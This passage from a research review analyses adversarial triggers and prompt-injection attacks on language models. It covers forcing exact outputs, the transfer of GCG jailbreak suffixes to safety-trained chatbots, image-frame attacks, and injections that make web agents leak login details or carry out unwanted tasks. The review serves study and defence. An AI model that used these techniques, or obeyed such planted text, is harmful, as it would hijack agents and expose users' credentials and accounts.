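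The evidence for the geometric explanation is still weak for two reasons. First, UMAP can distort distances, and Subhash and colleagues warn that reducing the dimensions may give an incomplete picture. Second, GPT-2 computes its next-token probabilities from the final layer, so a trigger that makes racist text likely should have something in common with racist text there, whatever the reason it works. A better test would be to check, ideally in an earlier layer, whether a trigger's distance from the target texts predicts its success. For example, word orders that fail should lie further from those texts than word orders that work.

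Mehrabi and colleagues found evidence that triggers don't have to be complete nonsense. They added a term to the objective to reward triggers that are probable text on their own. The resulting triggers were less strange, and two of three automatic classifiers found them more effective than the originals. However, they were also more toxic, which probably explains the improvement. In the same experiments, attack messages chosen for being non-toxic were the least effective. Hostile input commonly leads to a hostile reply, and some triggers may work partly because the model responds to hostility in their fragments.

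A later study looked at the role of each token. Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, used a variant of GCG to find ten-token prompts for six open models. Each prompt had to make the model write one exact continuation, with no user text in between, so these prompts were not universal. The main analysis covered 208 prompts for Pythia-6.9B and found that their tokens played different parts:

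- Some did nothing. In 73.2% of the prompts, at least one token could go without changing the continuation, and those prompts or their shortened versions had lost 2.6 tokens on average. The search has to fill all ten positions, whether or not it needs them.
- Others were fillers. They had to be there, but many unrelated tokens would do equally well.
- Keywords had few substitutes, usually with related meanings, such as "Irish" for "Ireland".
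- The last token mattered most. It was hardly ever removable, and almost any replacement ruined the result.

Most pairs of neighbouring tokens inside these prompts never occur together in Pythia's training data. But the pair formed by the prompt's last token and the continuation's first is about as common there as a pair in ordinary text, so a prompt that looks like nonsense can still lead naturally into its continuation.

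Changing a single keyword sometimes changed the continuation in a sensible way. In one case, replacing "Phoenix" with "Toronto" turned "the largest city in Arizona" into "the largest city in Canada". Similarly, replacing a group name in the GPT-2 trigger leads to hostile text about a different group.

Ordinary text showed many of the same patterns. When Rakotonirina and colleagues ran the pruning test on Wikipedia passages, they could remove 61% of the tokens, on average, without changing what Pythia wrote next. The last token was again the most important. Models seem to rely on a few influential tokens even in normal text, and a search that selects only for the right output can find those tokens without the grammar around them.

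Word order still mattered. When Rakotonirina and colleagues shuffled all of a prompt's tokens, the new continuations had almost nothing in common with the original ones. Keeping the last token in place made them only slightly more similar. The prompt's effect therefore depends on more than its keywords and final token, just as the "why" trigger for BiDAF depended on more than the word "because".

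In all 100 GPT-2 samples from the 2019 test, the group's name came immediately before the generated text, where it should have the most influence. When a user's text follows the trigger, the user's last word takes that position, so the trigger's final word should have less influence on the model's first word. The trigger's other words can still affect the tone.

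## Why is a chosen answer or text harder to force than a chosen class?

The most effective triggers in the 2019 study were short ones against classifiers. The single word "nobody" made a model label 99.43% of SNLI's entailment examples as contradictions. Three words cut a classifier's accuracy on positive film reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%, and another three, "comedy comedy blutarsky", cut it on negative reviews from 86.6% to 23.6%. Even the best ten-word trigger against BiDAF, a reading-comprehension model, failed on more than half of the questions. Wallace and colleagues didn't try to force a particular text from GPT-2.

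The classification attacks were targeted too. A film review has only two possible labels, so any mistake on a positive review produces the attacker's target, "negative". SNLI has three labels, so for entailment examples the attacker could choose between two wrong ones. The trigger "nobody" led to contradiction, while "championship" moved 98.40% of the examples to neutral. Targeting a chosen output therefore doesn't by itself make an attack hard. The tasks differ mainly in the outputs that the model can give.

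### What each success rate measures

The percentages for different tasks aren't directly comparable, because each task has its own criterion for success.

| Attack | What counts as a success | With the trigger | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | The model labels a positive review "negative" | 70.9% | 13.8% with no trigger |
| SNLI | The model labels an entailment example "contradiction" | 99.4% | 2.0% with no trigger |
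| SQuAD, on BiDAF | The answer matches the target word for word | 31.6% to 48.3% | 0.6% to 28.6% with the answer alone |
| GPT-2 | A person judges the sample explicitly racist | 63% | 2% with the group's name alone |

A model's random guesses also help the attacker much more in some tasks than in others. A trigger that only confused the film-review classifier into choosing labels at random would still succeed half the time, and one that did the same on SNLI would succeed a third of the time. A reading-comprehension model that chose spans at random would almost never return the target. Random guessing cannot explain the 99.4% on SNLI, but it could account for part of the 70.9% on film reviews.

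The GPT-2 criterion is loose in a different way. Many different texts count as racist, so an attack can succeed without GPT-2 writing any sentence that the attacker had in mind.

### Counting the outputs

A paragraph of $n$ words contains $n$ one-word spans, $n-1$ two-word spans and so on, for a total of $n(n+1)/2$. Putting a ten-word trigger in front of a 120-word paragraph makes $n$ 130, which gives 8,515 spans. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so it has 50,000¹⁰, or about 10⁴⁷, possible ten-token outputs.

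A short trigger can't produce most of the possible output strings. Suppose GPT-2 receives only a six-token prefix and always writes the most probable next token (greedy decoding). Each prefix then leads to exactly one continuation, so the 10²⁸ or so six-token prefixes can produce at most about 10²⁸ different ten-token outputs. That is no more than one in every 6 × 10¹⁸ possible ten-token strings.

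This limit matters less than it seems, because nearly all of those strings are gibberish that no attacker would want. If about 30 tokens made sense at each step, there would be 30¹⁰, or about 6 × 10¹⁴, sensible ten-token texts, and more than 10¹³ prefixes for each one. So counting doesn't rule out a trigger for any particular sentence, but it doesn't show that one exists either, since huge numbers of prefixes might lead to the same few continuations.

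With random sampling, a single prefix can lead to many outputs, so a trigger's success depends on how probable it makes the chosen one. According to *Taming AI Bots* (2023), a well-trained model gives every meaningful sentence some probability above zero, but the model is "controllable" only if, for every meaningful sentence, some starting text makes that sentence almost certain. An attacker needs something close to controllability, and a universal attacker needs more, because the same trigger has to work with many different inputs.

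### Every token has to be right

The probability of a text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so small shortfalls compound. If a trigger gives each token of a ten-token target a probability of 0.9, the whole target has a probability of 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. For the target to appear half the time, each token would need a probability of about 0.93. A classifier predicts only one label, and BiDAF predicts two positions, the start and end of the answer span.

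Greedy decoding only requires the target token to be the most probable one at each step. Ten target tokens with probabilities of 0.4 will therefore appear every time if every rival is less probable, even though the product of their probabilities is only about 0.0001. But if even one target token ranks second, the attack fails every time. Jones and colleagues note that a product of at least 0.5 guarantees success, and that their prompts often succeeded with much lower values.

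Some tokens in a real sentence are also easier to force than others. After "Bernie", the name "Sanders" is already likely, even with little effect from the trigger. If the first token of a ten-token target has a probability of 0.9 and the other nine have 0.99 each, the product is 0.82, compared with 0.35 if all ten had 0.9. The probability of the full target therefore falls more slowly with length for a text that becomes predictable once it has begun than for a string of random tokens.

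### The conflict with the user's text

In the GPT-2 attack, the user's text comes between the trigger and the output. Suppose the attacker wants the model to write "the moon is made of cheese". One user's text ends with "My train leaves at", and another's with "Dear Professor Lee,". A fluent model would continue the first with a time and the second with the opening of a letter. The trigger would have to make the moon sentence more probable than the natural continuation of these and all other user texts.

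A text generator has to continue whatever input it receives, which is why Wallace and colleagues considered it impossible to force one specific text regardless of the input and aimed for similar content instead. Classifiers and extractive readers don't have this problem. A film-review classifier chooses between the same two labels for every review, and BiDAF's answer doesn't have to continue the input.

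Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, proved a related limit for a language model's attention mechanism. An attention layer computes a new list of numbers for each token by mixing contributions from the tokens it can draw on. Take a prompt of $k$ tokens that the attacker controls, together with some fixed text. For any position $i$ in the fixed text, the desired output of the layer is out of reach if

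$$\lVert Y_{\perp}^{\,i} \rVert > k\,\gamma_i$$

Here $Y^{\,i}$ is what the layer would output at that position if it received only the fixed text, and $Y_{\perp}^{\,i}$ is the part of it at right angles to the desired output, which the prompt has to cancel. The number $\gamma_i$ limits how much each prompt token can contribute, and it depends on the fixed text, the layer's parameters and the maximum size of token representations. A prompt twice as long can cancel up to twice as much. The theorem covers a single attention layer and identifies some outputs that the prompt can't produce, but it doesn't show how often this happens in a complete model. It still gives a precise reason why a short trigger may be unable to override the text around it.

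Forcing an exact text is possible when a model replies to the user rather than continuing the user's sentence. *Efficient Universal Goal Hijacking with Semantics-guided Prompt Organization* (2024) attempts the task that the 2019 study abandoned. The attacker adds one fixed suffix to every user's prompt, and the attack succeeds only if the response is the same as the target text. In one example, a user asks for the boiling point of water and the model replies that the user's device faces severe security risks. The reply is absurd as an answer but still grammatical. The suffix also comes after the user's text, so no user text separates it from the response.

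*Manipulating LLM Web Agents with Indirect Prompt Injection Attack* (2025) sets a similar goal for web agents, which are language models that operate websites. It adapts GCG to search for one trigger that makes a fixed target sequence probable across many web pages, with different text before and after the trigger on each. This is the universal objective from 2019, with an exact output in place of a target set. An agent's instructions list the actions it can take, so its output has a more predictable form than free text, which probably makes the attack easier.

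### Forcing one token

Forcing a single next token falls between forcing a class and forcing a whole text. It is like classification, but with tens of thousands of labels. Bhargava and colleagues tested how often they could force a chosen token on three open models with 7 to 40 billion parameters. For each passage from Wikipedia, they searched for a prompt of up to ten tokens that, placed before the passage, would make the target the model's most probable next token. The GPT-2 trigger was also placed first, but here the search produced a new prompt for every case.

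| Target token | Share of cases in which the search succeeded |
|---|---|
| The word that really came next in the passage | At least 97% on every model |
| One of the model's 75 most probable next tokens | At least 85% on every model |
| A token drawn evenly from the model's whole ranking | 46% on Falcon-7b |

A target's initial probability affects whether the search can force it. The search nearly always succeeded when the target was the real next word, but failed more than half the time when targets were drawn from the model's whole probability ranking. Among the targets it did reach, however, improbable tokens needed about as many prompt tokens as probable ones. Four or fewer prompt tokens were sometimes enough to make one of the least probable tokens the most probable.

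These figures are lower limits on what is possible for a single passage, because a better search might find prompts that this one missed. They are not estimates for universal triggers, because the search did not average over passages, and a prompt that forces "banana" after one passage may do nothing after the next. Even with a prompt tailored to one passage and only one token to force, an arbitrary target was harder to reach than the "contradiction" label was with one word for all entailment examples.

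### Forcing two or three tokens

Jones and colleagues used ARCA to search for prompts that make a model write an exact short phrase. From online comments, they collected 68 toxic phrases of one token, 332 of two tokens and 592 of three. For each phrase, they tried prompts of two to eight tokens, with five random starts for each search. The prompt couldn't share any tokens with the phrase, so the model couldn't copy the phrase from it. No user text followed the prompt, and a run succeeded only if greedy decoding produced the phrase exactly.

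Every search method tested on three-token phrases failed more often than it succeeded. Some of these phrases may have been impossible for any prompt to produce, so success rates were also calculated using only the phrases that at least one run of any method had produced. By that measure, on a GPT-2 model with 762 million parameters, ARCA's average success rate was 58%, compared with 29% for AutoPrompt, the descendant of the 2019 search. A third method, GBDA, which adjusts a mixture of tokens at each position and picks real tokens at the end, reached 4%.

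The 58% is optimistic because it excludes the phrases that no method could force. The gap between the methods is more informative. All three targeted the same phrases on the same model, yet one succeeded twice as often as another and about fifteen times as often as the third, so much of the measured difficulty of forcing a text comes from the search rather than the model. The 2019 results have the same limitation, particularly since a wider beam improved the reading-comprehension attack but made little difference to the attacks on classifiers.

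Names were easier to force. When the targets were the 100 US senators of October 2022, ARCA found a working prompt in 72% of runs on the same GPT-2 model and AutoPrompt in 58%, with no names excluded as unreachable. This is probably because a senator's first name makes the surname highly probable, so the prompt mostly has to produce the first name. Restricting the prompts to lowercase tokens lowered the rates to 55% for ARCA and 30% for AutoPrompt, which shows that working prompts are harder to find when there are fewer tokens to choose from.

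### Forcing whole sentences

In *Talking Nonsense*, Cherepanova and Zou (2024) measured how an attack's success depends on its target text. They used GCG to build a separate 20-token prompt for each of 800 targets: opening sentences from Wikipedia articles, news headlines, first sentences of company emails, and harmful statements from a safety benchmark. They tested the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna, two families of open chatbots. An attack succeeded if the model's output, generated without random sampling, included the whole target.

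Longer targets were much harder to force. For targets of up to ten tokens, the search succeeded 91% of the time on the smaller Vicuna and 71% on the smaller Llama 2. For targets of more than 22 tokens, it succeeded less than 20% of the time on Vicuna and less than 10% on Llama 2. Cherepanova and Zou suggest that the prompt mainly influences the first tokens of the output, because later tokens depend increasingly on what the model has already written.

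The kind of text mattered as well:

| Target texts | Vicuna 7B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful statements | 81% | 55% | 42% |
| Wikipedia sentences | 66% | 40% | 30% |
| News headlines | 40% | 29% | 13% |
| Company emails | 35% | 20% | 13% |

The harmful statements and Wikipedia sentences had the lowest average perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a model. The order in the table therefore suggests that predictable texts are easier to force. This is weak evidence by itself, because there were only four collections and they also differed in other ways. Across all targets, Cherepanova and Zou found no clear relationship between a text's perplexity and whether the attack succeeded.

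Two other tests support the idea better. In the first, the targets were strings of random tokens, and the success rate fell below 3%. The second compared the smaller Llama 2 with a version that other researchers had trained to forget the Harry Potter books. With the same 60 facts from the books as targets, the success rate was 66% on the original model and 36% on the altered one, where the facts had a higher perplexity. Both models have the same architecture and the targets were identical, so differences in length can't explain the gap. However, the extra training may have changed more than the probability of those facts.

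Surprisingly, the harmful statements were the easiest to force, even though the developers of Llama 2 had trained it to avoid such text. Cherepanova and Zou infer that this training doesn't carry over well to gibberish prompts. The result suggests that the difficulty of forcing a text depends less on whether it is forbidden than on how natural it is for the model.

The successful prompts were also fragile. Removing or replacing a single token stopped more than 70% of them from working, and deleting the punctuation stopped 97%. These prompts were fitted to one exact sequence, with no other text in the input. A universal trigger has to work even when the surrounding text changes, so the 91% and 71% are a poor guide to how often one trigger could force a sentence across many inputs.

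### How long does the attack have to be?

More trigger tokens can partly make up for a harder target. When Cherepanova and Zou extended their prompts from 20 to 30 tokens, the success rate on Llama 2 rose from 40% to 67% for Wikipedia sentences and from 29% to 47% for headlines.

Geiping, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Coercing LLMs to Do and Reveal (Almost) Anything*, varied the lengths of both the attack and the target. Their targets were random numbers, which the chatbot Llama 2 would be unlikely to write otherwise. With 256 attack tokens, they could make it write a particular 15-digit number. Longer numbers generally needed longer attacks, and the attack may have to grow faster than the target. If so, the model's maximum input length would limit how long a text anyone can force. But randomness in the search left the exact relationship unclear, and Geiping and colleagues expect a better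 search method to change it. Their success rate also counted partial matches, so it is more lenient than one requiring an exact match.

*Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations* (Fort, 2023) reports exact figures for shorter targets. Fort gave a 70-million-parameter model 40 random tokens and replaced the first few to make the model continue with a random target. For each position in turn, he tried every token in the vocabulary and kept the one that worked best.

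| Target length | Replaced tokens needed for 50% success | Replaced tokens per target token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| 2 tokens | 16.7 | 8.4 |
| 4 tokens | 33.4 | 8.4 |

When the target grew from two tokens to four, the attack also had to double in length. This doesn't show the faster growth that Geiping and colleagues suspected, but four tokens may be too few to reveal it. At about eight replaced tokens per target token, forcing ten random tokens would take more than 80. Cherepanova and Zou usually succeeded with 20 when the target was a natural sentence of ten tokens or fewer. The models and searches were different, but the difference is in the direction one would expect if predictable text takes fewer tokens to force.

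### When few outputs don't help

The size of the output space can't fully explain the difference, because some class labels are hard to force too. On SNLI, the same kind of one-word attack on the same model ranged from almost always succeeding to almost always failing. The table's figures with a trigger cover the most damaging words for each true label.

| True label | Label after the attack | Without a trigger | With a trigger |
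|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | Contradiction | 2.0% | 95.9% to 99.4% (two words) |
| Entailment | Neutral | 8.6% | 94.2% to 98.4% (three words) |
| Neutral | Contradiction | 8.6% | 76.1% to 91.5% (five words) |
| Contradiction | Neutral | 10.1% | 29.0% to 36.0% (five words) |

The five words in the last row also reduced how often the model chose entailment, from 5.1% to between 0.03% and 2.9%. Triggers meant to produce entailment largely failed, probably because that label depends on the words the two sentences share.

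An output seems easier to force when a fixed piece of text can supply the evidence the model uses for it. "Nobody" is evidence of a contradiction in almost any SNLI example, whereas the evidence for entailment depends on the particular pair of sentences. An exact continuation is more like entailment, because how natural it seems depends on the text before it.

### When the attacker adds an output

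The reading-comprehension attack shows that a large output space can be manageable if the attacker can add to it. A 120-word paragraph has 7,260 possible answer spans. Almost none of them is an answer that an attacker would want, and an extractive model can't return a phrase that isn't there. A ten-word trigger adds 1,255 spans, one of which is the target. Planting the answer this way makes the attack possible, and BiDAF triggers succeeded on about 46% of questions overall. The attacker also doesn't have to make the model generate the answer one token at a time.

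Unlike BiDAF, GPT-2 has no step that selects text from its input, but chatbots can repeat text on request. Cherepanova and Zou compared their gibberish prompts with the plain instruction "Repeat this sentence", followed by the target. For Wikipedia sentences on the smaller Vicuna, the average loss per token was 0.26 with the gibberish and 0.09 with the instruction, or typical token probabilities of 0.77 and 0.91. On the smaller Llama 2, the gibberish worked better, with a loss of 0.60 against 1.9. So for some chatbots, including the text in the prompt and asking for it raises its probability more than a long search for gibberish does. How hard a text is to force depends on whether the attacker may include it in the input, as with BiDAF. However, a person or a filter can recognize a visible request more easily, and the comparison didn't include any other user text that could compete with the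 request.

### Images can force exact sentences

The clearest evidence that universal attacks may be able to force long outputs comes from images. In *Semantic Router*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) attacked three open models that answer questions about pictures: LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3. They computed a single pattern and added it to every picture as a frame six pixels wide. The pattern had to make the model write one exact sentence for pictures of one kind, such as trucks, and a different exact sentence for another kind, such as mountains. The request was always "Describe this image", and the sentences were unrelated to the pictures.

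On pictures that the search hadn't used, the models wrote the ten-word target sentence, with every word in order, in 83% of cases. If all ten words were equally difficult, each would need a success rate above 98%. With 15-word sentences, the rate was 78% on Qwen and 83% on InternVL. With five kinds of picture and five four-word targets, the average fell to 54%.

Li and colleagues think the later words become easier to force once the model has begun the wrong sentence. This qualifies the argument about compounding errors, because the opening may be the hardest part to force, and the model's fluency may then help the attacker. It is still consistent with the results on length from Cherepanova and Zou, because every additional word is another chance to fail, and a 22-token sentence contains more than one surprising word.

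These attacks were universal only in a limited sense, because they worked on new pictures only of the kinds the attacker had chosen, and the wording of the request stayed the same in the main experiments. But the task was in one way harder than forcing the same sentence every time, because the same frame had to produce different sentences for different pictures.

### Why text gives the attacker less room

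Pixels give an attacker two advantages over tokens. The attacker can adjust each pixel slightly and follow the gradient directly, which tokens don't allow. There are also far more patterns to choose from. The frame covers 7,056 pixels, each with three colours and 256 levels per colour, which gives about 10⁵¹⁰⁰⁰ possible frames, compared with 10²⁸ six-token triggers.

The amount of space an attack can use seems to matter. When Li and colleagues raised the number of one-word targets for Qwen from two to nine, the frame's success rate fell from 93% to 31%. Four small corner patches, totaling 1,600 pixels, did worse than the frame when there were many targets, and with eight targets they never succeeded on LLaVA or Qwen.

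But comparing the frame with the GPT-2 trigger can't isolate the effect of discrete text, because the image models are newer and larger, reply to a request instead of continuing a user's sentence, and received the same request each time. The search method mattered a lot here too. On the same two-target task with the frame, an earlier image attack never succeeded on LLaVA, while the new method succeeded on 95% of test pictures.

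Fort attacked the same model in two ways: by replacing input tokens and by changing their activations, the numbers that represent each token inside the model. Controlling the activations of one input token could force about 24 random output tokens, half the time. When he replaced tokens instead, he needed about eight input tokens to force each output token. The target was equally exact in both cases, so the difference came from what the attacker could change.

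Fort explains the gap by counting bits, the number of yes-or-no choices needed to specify something. Picking one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes about 16 bits. The activations of one token in this model are 512 numbers of 16 bits each, or 8,192 bits. If control depends only on the number of bits, choosing an input token should give an attacker about 1/500 as much control as setting its activations. The measured ratio was about 1/200, so tokens were somewhat more effective per bit, but they gave the attacker far fewer bits.

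On the same scale, choosing among SNLI's three labels takes 1.6 bits, choosing one of 8,515 spans takes 13, and choosing a ten-token string takes 156. Fort's token attack needed about eight bits of input for each bit of output. At that rate, one trigger word of 16 bits could determine about two bits, enough for a three-way label. The eight free words in a SQuAD trigger could determine about 15 bits, enough for a span. A six-token GPT-2 trigger could determine about 11 bits, less than a single arbitrary token. These estimates match the 2019 results strikingly well, but the rate comes from one small model with random targets. It also wrongly implies that a word can force "entailment" as easily as "contradiction", so the number of bits can explain only part of the difficulty.

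Fort also tested attacks separated from the output by other text. With up to 100 random tokens in between, control of the activations was as strong as before, and with about 2,000 he could still force around eight tokens, so distance alone doesn't protect the output. However, he had fitted each attack to the exact text that followed it, which an attacker with a universal trigger can't do. When he required a single change to the activations to work for several texts at once, each with its own target, the length of output he could force fell roughly in proportion to the number of texts. A universal trigger needs only one target for all its inputs, which should reduce that length less than a separate target for each would.

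## Do triggers work on models they were not built for, and on current ones?

An attacker who can't see a system's parameters can build a trigger on a substitute model and hope it transfers. Wallace and colleagues tested their BiDAF triggers on three other SQuAD models that they hadn't used in the search for triggers.

### Three other SQuAD readers

Of the three other models, QANet uses convolutions and attention in place of BiDAF's LSTMs. The other two are BiDAF models with different inputs. One uses ELMo embeddings, which depend on the surrounding sentence, and the other applies convolutions to the characters of each word. QANet gave exactly the right answer to 65.0% of SQuAD's development questions, the ELMo model to 71.6% and the character-level model to 68.4%, all higher than the 63.5% of the BiDAF model under attack.

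Each cell in the table gives the percentage success rates of the target answer alone, the trigger built on one BiDAF model, and the trigger built on two.

| Question type | QANet | ELMo reader | Character-level reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why | 3.2 → 14.2 → 14.2 | 12.9 → 49.7 → 49.7 | 0.0 → 20.6 → 20.6 |
| Who | 14.5 → 21.9 → 28.9 | 1.0 → 4.2 → 7.3 | 10.4 → 15.4 → 33.5 |
| When | 19.2 → 20.8 → 25.1 | 26.5 → 31.4 → 24.8 | 7.7 → 18.0 → 18.4 |
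| Where | 5.4 → 9.4 → 14.4 | 0.6 → 5.9 → 30.7 | 0.2 → 9.4 → 8.4 |
| All four, weighted by number of questions | 13 → 19 → 24 | 9 → 15 → 20 | 7 → 15 → 23 |

The triggers built for BiDAF alone worked on about 46% of questions when used on BiDAF, and their success rate fell by well over half on other models. Much of the remaining success came from the planted answer, since the words around it added only 5 to 8 percentage points on those models, compared with 28 on BiDAF.

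Triggers built on two BiDAF models transferred better. Their overall rate fell to about 37% on BiDAF but rose by 4 to 8 points on each of the other three models. Even the small variety between two training seeds seems to make the search rely less on the quirks of a single model. But the "why" trigger stayed the same, and of the nine other rates outside BiDAF, seven rose and two fell. On the ELMo reader, the two-model "when" trigger did slightly worse than the bare date.

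The ELMo reader was the most accurate of the four models on ordinary questions, yet the "why" trigger worked on it more often than on BiDAF (49.7% against 31.6%). Without a trigger, the ELMo reader gave exactly the right answer to only 44.5% of the "why" questions.

Some of this transfer may have little to do with the gradient search. Wallace and colleagues also tested their association triggers, made of random words that often appear near answers in SQuAD, on the same readers. Weighted in the same way, these worked on about 18% of questions for QANet, 14% for the ELMo reader and 20% for the character-level reader. They did about as well as the one-model triggers on QANet and the ELMo reader, and better on the character-level reader. For "who" questions, the association trigger reached 32.5% on the character-level reader, almost the same as the 33.5% for the two-model trigger. The comparison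 favors the association triggers, because each was the best of 20 by its average over five models, including these three. Still, part of the transfer may come from shared training data. All the readers were trained on the same questions, so they probably learned some of the same associations between answers and nearby words. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they attacked only models trained on the same dataset, and they leave cross-dataset triggers to future work.

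Their classification triggers transferred much better. They built one-word triggers for SNLI on two models with different architectures and tested them on a third, which used ELMo embeddings. Each of the five triggers for entailment examples cut its accuracy from 90.9% to about 1% or less. Searching on two architectures provides more variety than searching on two random seeds, but a class label is also an easier target, so this comparison can't show which difference mattered more.

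### Where the 72% comes from

Wallace and colleagues write in their abstract that triggers cause 72% of "why" questions in SQuAD to receive the answer "to kill american people". This figure, often quoted as the strength of the reading-comprehension attack, comes from the ELMo reader and a trigger the researchers had adjusted to that reader.

The ten-token "why" trigger from the BiDAF search scored 49.7% on the ELMo reader, or 77 of 155 questions. Wallace and colleagues then removed tokens from it and queried the ELMo reader to find the best shortened version. That version kept three of the six words and punctuation marks before the target answer and scored 72.9%, or 113 questions. Removing tokens always made the triggers worse on BiDAF, so the benefit of the discarded tokens was specific to BiDAF.

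The 49.7% is a transfer rate in the strict sense, because the attacker builds the trigger elsewhere, without querying the target system. The 72.9% assumes an attacker who has no access to the model's parameters but can query it many times and keep whichever trigger works best. This is realistic for a public service but not for a private one.

Choosing the best version can also inflate its score. Six removable tokens allow 64 versions, and Wallace and colleagues don't mention a separate set of questions for choosing among them. If they chose using the same 155 questions they report results on, some of the best version's lead is luck. With that few questions, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 65% to 79%, before accounting for the selection. Luck could plausibly have added several points, but hardly the whole 23-point gain.

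The "why" questions also make up only about 1.5% of the development set, and triggers work better on them than on the other types. On the ELMo reader, the best shortened triggers for the other types succeeded 9.5% ("who"), 42.8% ("when") and 51.3% ("where") of the time. The average success rate of the four shortened triggers, weighted by the number of questions of each type, was about 31%.

### Larger text generators

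Wallace and colleagues also tested their GPT-2 trigger on the 345-million-parameter version of the model and sorted 100 samples by the same criteria as before. Of these, 58% were explicitly racist (compared with 63% for the smaller model), 18% were racial but not offensive, 21% were offensive but not racist, and 3% were neither. The larger model's text was more fluent.

With 100 samples from each model, a gap of five points could easily be due to chance, so there is no sign that the trigger lost strength. But this was an easy case for transfer, because the two models share a design, a vocabulary and a training collection, and differ mainly in size. The test also has the same weaknesses as the original one, since no user text followed the trigger and the same researchers labelled the samples. They also did not report a rate for the larger model with only the group's name as the prompt. In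 small later experiments, Subhash and colleagues used the trigger to produce racist text from OPT-350M, a model from another company.

Jones and colleagues tested whether prompts transfer across a bigger gap, from a 762-million-parameter GPT-2 to GPT-3, which OpenAI offered only as an online service. They used 100 three-token prompts that ARCA had found, each of which made GPT-2 write a particular two-token toxic phrase. GPT-3's first token matched GPT-2's for half of the prompts, and it wrote something toxic for 20%. In some other cases, it expressed the same insult about a public figure in different words.

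Each of these prompts had its own target and was used without other text, so none was a universal trigger. It is also unclear how much of the 20% is due to the search, because some of ARCA's prompts are half-finished insults in recognizable English, which any model trained on web text might complete in a similar way.

### Chatbots trained to refuse

GPT-2 and the original GPT-3 only continued text, but developers trained later chatbots to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones. The GCG attack searches for a sequence of tokens to add to a harmful request so that the chatbot complies instead of refusing. In 2023, Zou and colleagues reported that triggers built with GCG on small open chatbots also worked on others, including commercial ones. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) tested that claim on 13 open models in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*.

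They built three triggers on each of the three model combinations that Zou and colleagues had found most effective. They then gave each model 25 harmful requests and measured how much each trigger raised the share it answered harmfully. Llama Guard, a model that classifies responses as safe or unsafe, judged the answers. Two of the 13 models, MPT-7B-Chat and Guanaco-7B, were susceptible to triggers from some of the combinations that didn't include them, while others, such as OpenChat-3.5-7B, were not.

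The triggers worked least well on the six models trained with preference optimisation. This training uses paired or ranked responses to shift a model towards those rated higher by people, or by another model used in their place. On three of the six (Llama-2-7B-Chat, Gemma-7B and one version of Starling-7B), the average increase was zero.

Triggers were still weak when built directly on such models. Those built on Llama-2-13B-Chat raised that model's rate of harmful answers by an average of four percentage points, or one more harmful answer per 25 requests. Triggers built on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chatbot failed on the 13-billion-parameter one, and vice versa, whereas triggers had transferred easily between two sizes of GPT-2.

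The kind of training probably explains part of this. Meade and colleagues took the Llama 2 base model, which had received no safety training, and trained it to imitate the answers of Llama-2-7B-Chat. On five sets of harmful requests without triggers, the imitation seemed just as safe as the original, giving harmful answers to 0.2% of requests, compared with 0.0% for the original. But a search for triggers broke the imitation's refusals within the first few steps, while the original resisted for much longer. The two models share a starting point and behave alike on requests without triggers, so the difference most likely lies in how they learned to refuse. A model's ability to refuse harmful requests therefore doesn't seem to ensure that it can withstand triggers.

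The paper's title uses "universal" to mean that a trigger works on every model, whereas Wallace and colleagues meant that it works on every input. Many of these triggers did generalize well across inputs. On four models that had learned safety only from example answers, triggers built on 25 requests worked even better on 25 new ones from the same collection. They also worked on requests about quite different subjects.

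Meade and colleagues conclude only that GCG doesn't reliably find triggers that transfer to models trained with preference optimisation. They tested a single search method and stopped each search after 24 hours, so they may have missed triggers that work well. They say that their results don't contradict those of Zou and colleagues, some of which they reproduced, including transfer to GPT-3.5 Turbo. They saw little transfer to GPT-4, but they draw no firm conclusion about either commercial model because OpenAI might have patched them or added filters. Cherepanova and Zou built a separate prompt for each target text and made Llama-2-7B-Chat write more than half of the harmful statements they tried.

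### Web pages that agents read

Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker putting a trigger on a web page. Language models now read web pages, e-mails and documents, and some can act on what they read. Planting text in such material to redirect the model is called indirect prompt injection.

In *Manipulating LLM Web Agents with Indirect Prompt Injection Attack* (2025), Johnson, Pham and Le placed triggers in the code of real web pages and tested them on an agent running Llama-3.1-8B. For each of five sites, they chose an action and built one trigger using 25 different user goals. On a chess site, the trigger had to make the agent give up its task with a message about cheating, which a site's owner might want to keep software from playing. On other sites, it had to make the agent click a certain link or close the browser tab.

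They tested each trigger with 200 user goals. An attempt counted as a success if the agent's response made the browser carry out the chosen action, even if the text differed slightly from the target, for example in its quotation marks. The lowest success rate on any site was 83%. When a trigger failed, the user's request often pointed to one obvious action, such as clicking the site's logo, and the agent tended to do that instead. Similarly, the specific words of a SQuAD question could lead BiDAF to answer from the original paragraph.

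Each of these triggers had to work with many instructions but on only one page. A second experiment kept the instruction fixed and varied the page, using a trigger meant to make the agent reveal a user's login details. The trigger obtained both the username and the password on seven of the eight login pages used to build it. On eleven new pages, it obtained both on three and at least one on six. With so few pages, the true rate could be much higher or lower, but the drop suggests that the trigger was partly specific to the pages used to build it. Neither experiment varied both the page and the instruction, whereas the SQuAD attack varied both paragraphs and questions.

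The single-site triggers failed when Johnson and colleagues tried them on two other models, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct.

### Automated injection in a simulated workplace

*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) used a stricter test of success. The agents worked in simulated office software with e-mail, banking, travel booking and team chat. Each of 80 test cases paired a legitimate task with an unwanted one, such as sending an e-mail to a stranger. An attack succeeded only if the state of the simulated system showed that the agent had carried out the unwanted task, so a reply that merely promised to do it didn't count.

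They compared two automated attacks, GCG and TAP. GCG produces strings of odd tokens, while TAP uses a second language model to write injections in ordinary prose and revise them based on the results. Each attack had a version for a single test case and a universal version built on 18 training cases. The universal versions resemble the SQuAD triggers because they consist of fixed text around a replaceable goal.

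| Attack | Qwen3-4B | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| GCG, one case | 23.0% | below 1% (transferred) |
| GCG, universal | 24.1% | below 1% (transferred) |
| TAP, one case | 44.6% | 4.5% |
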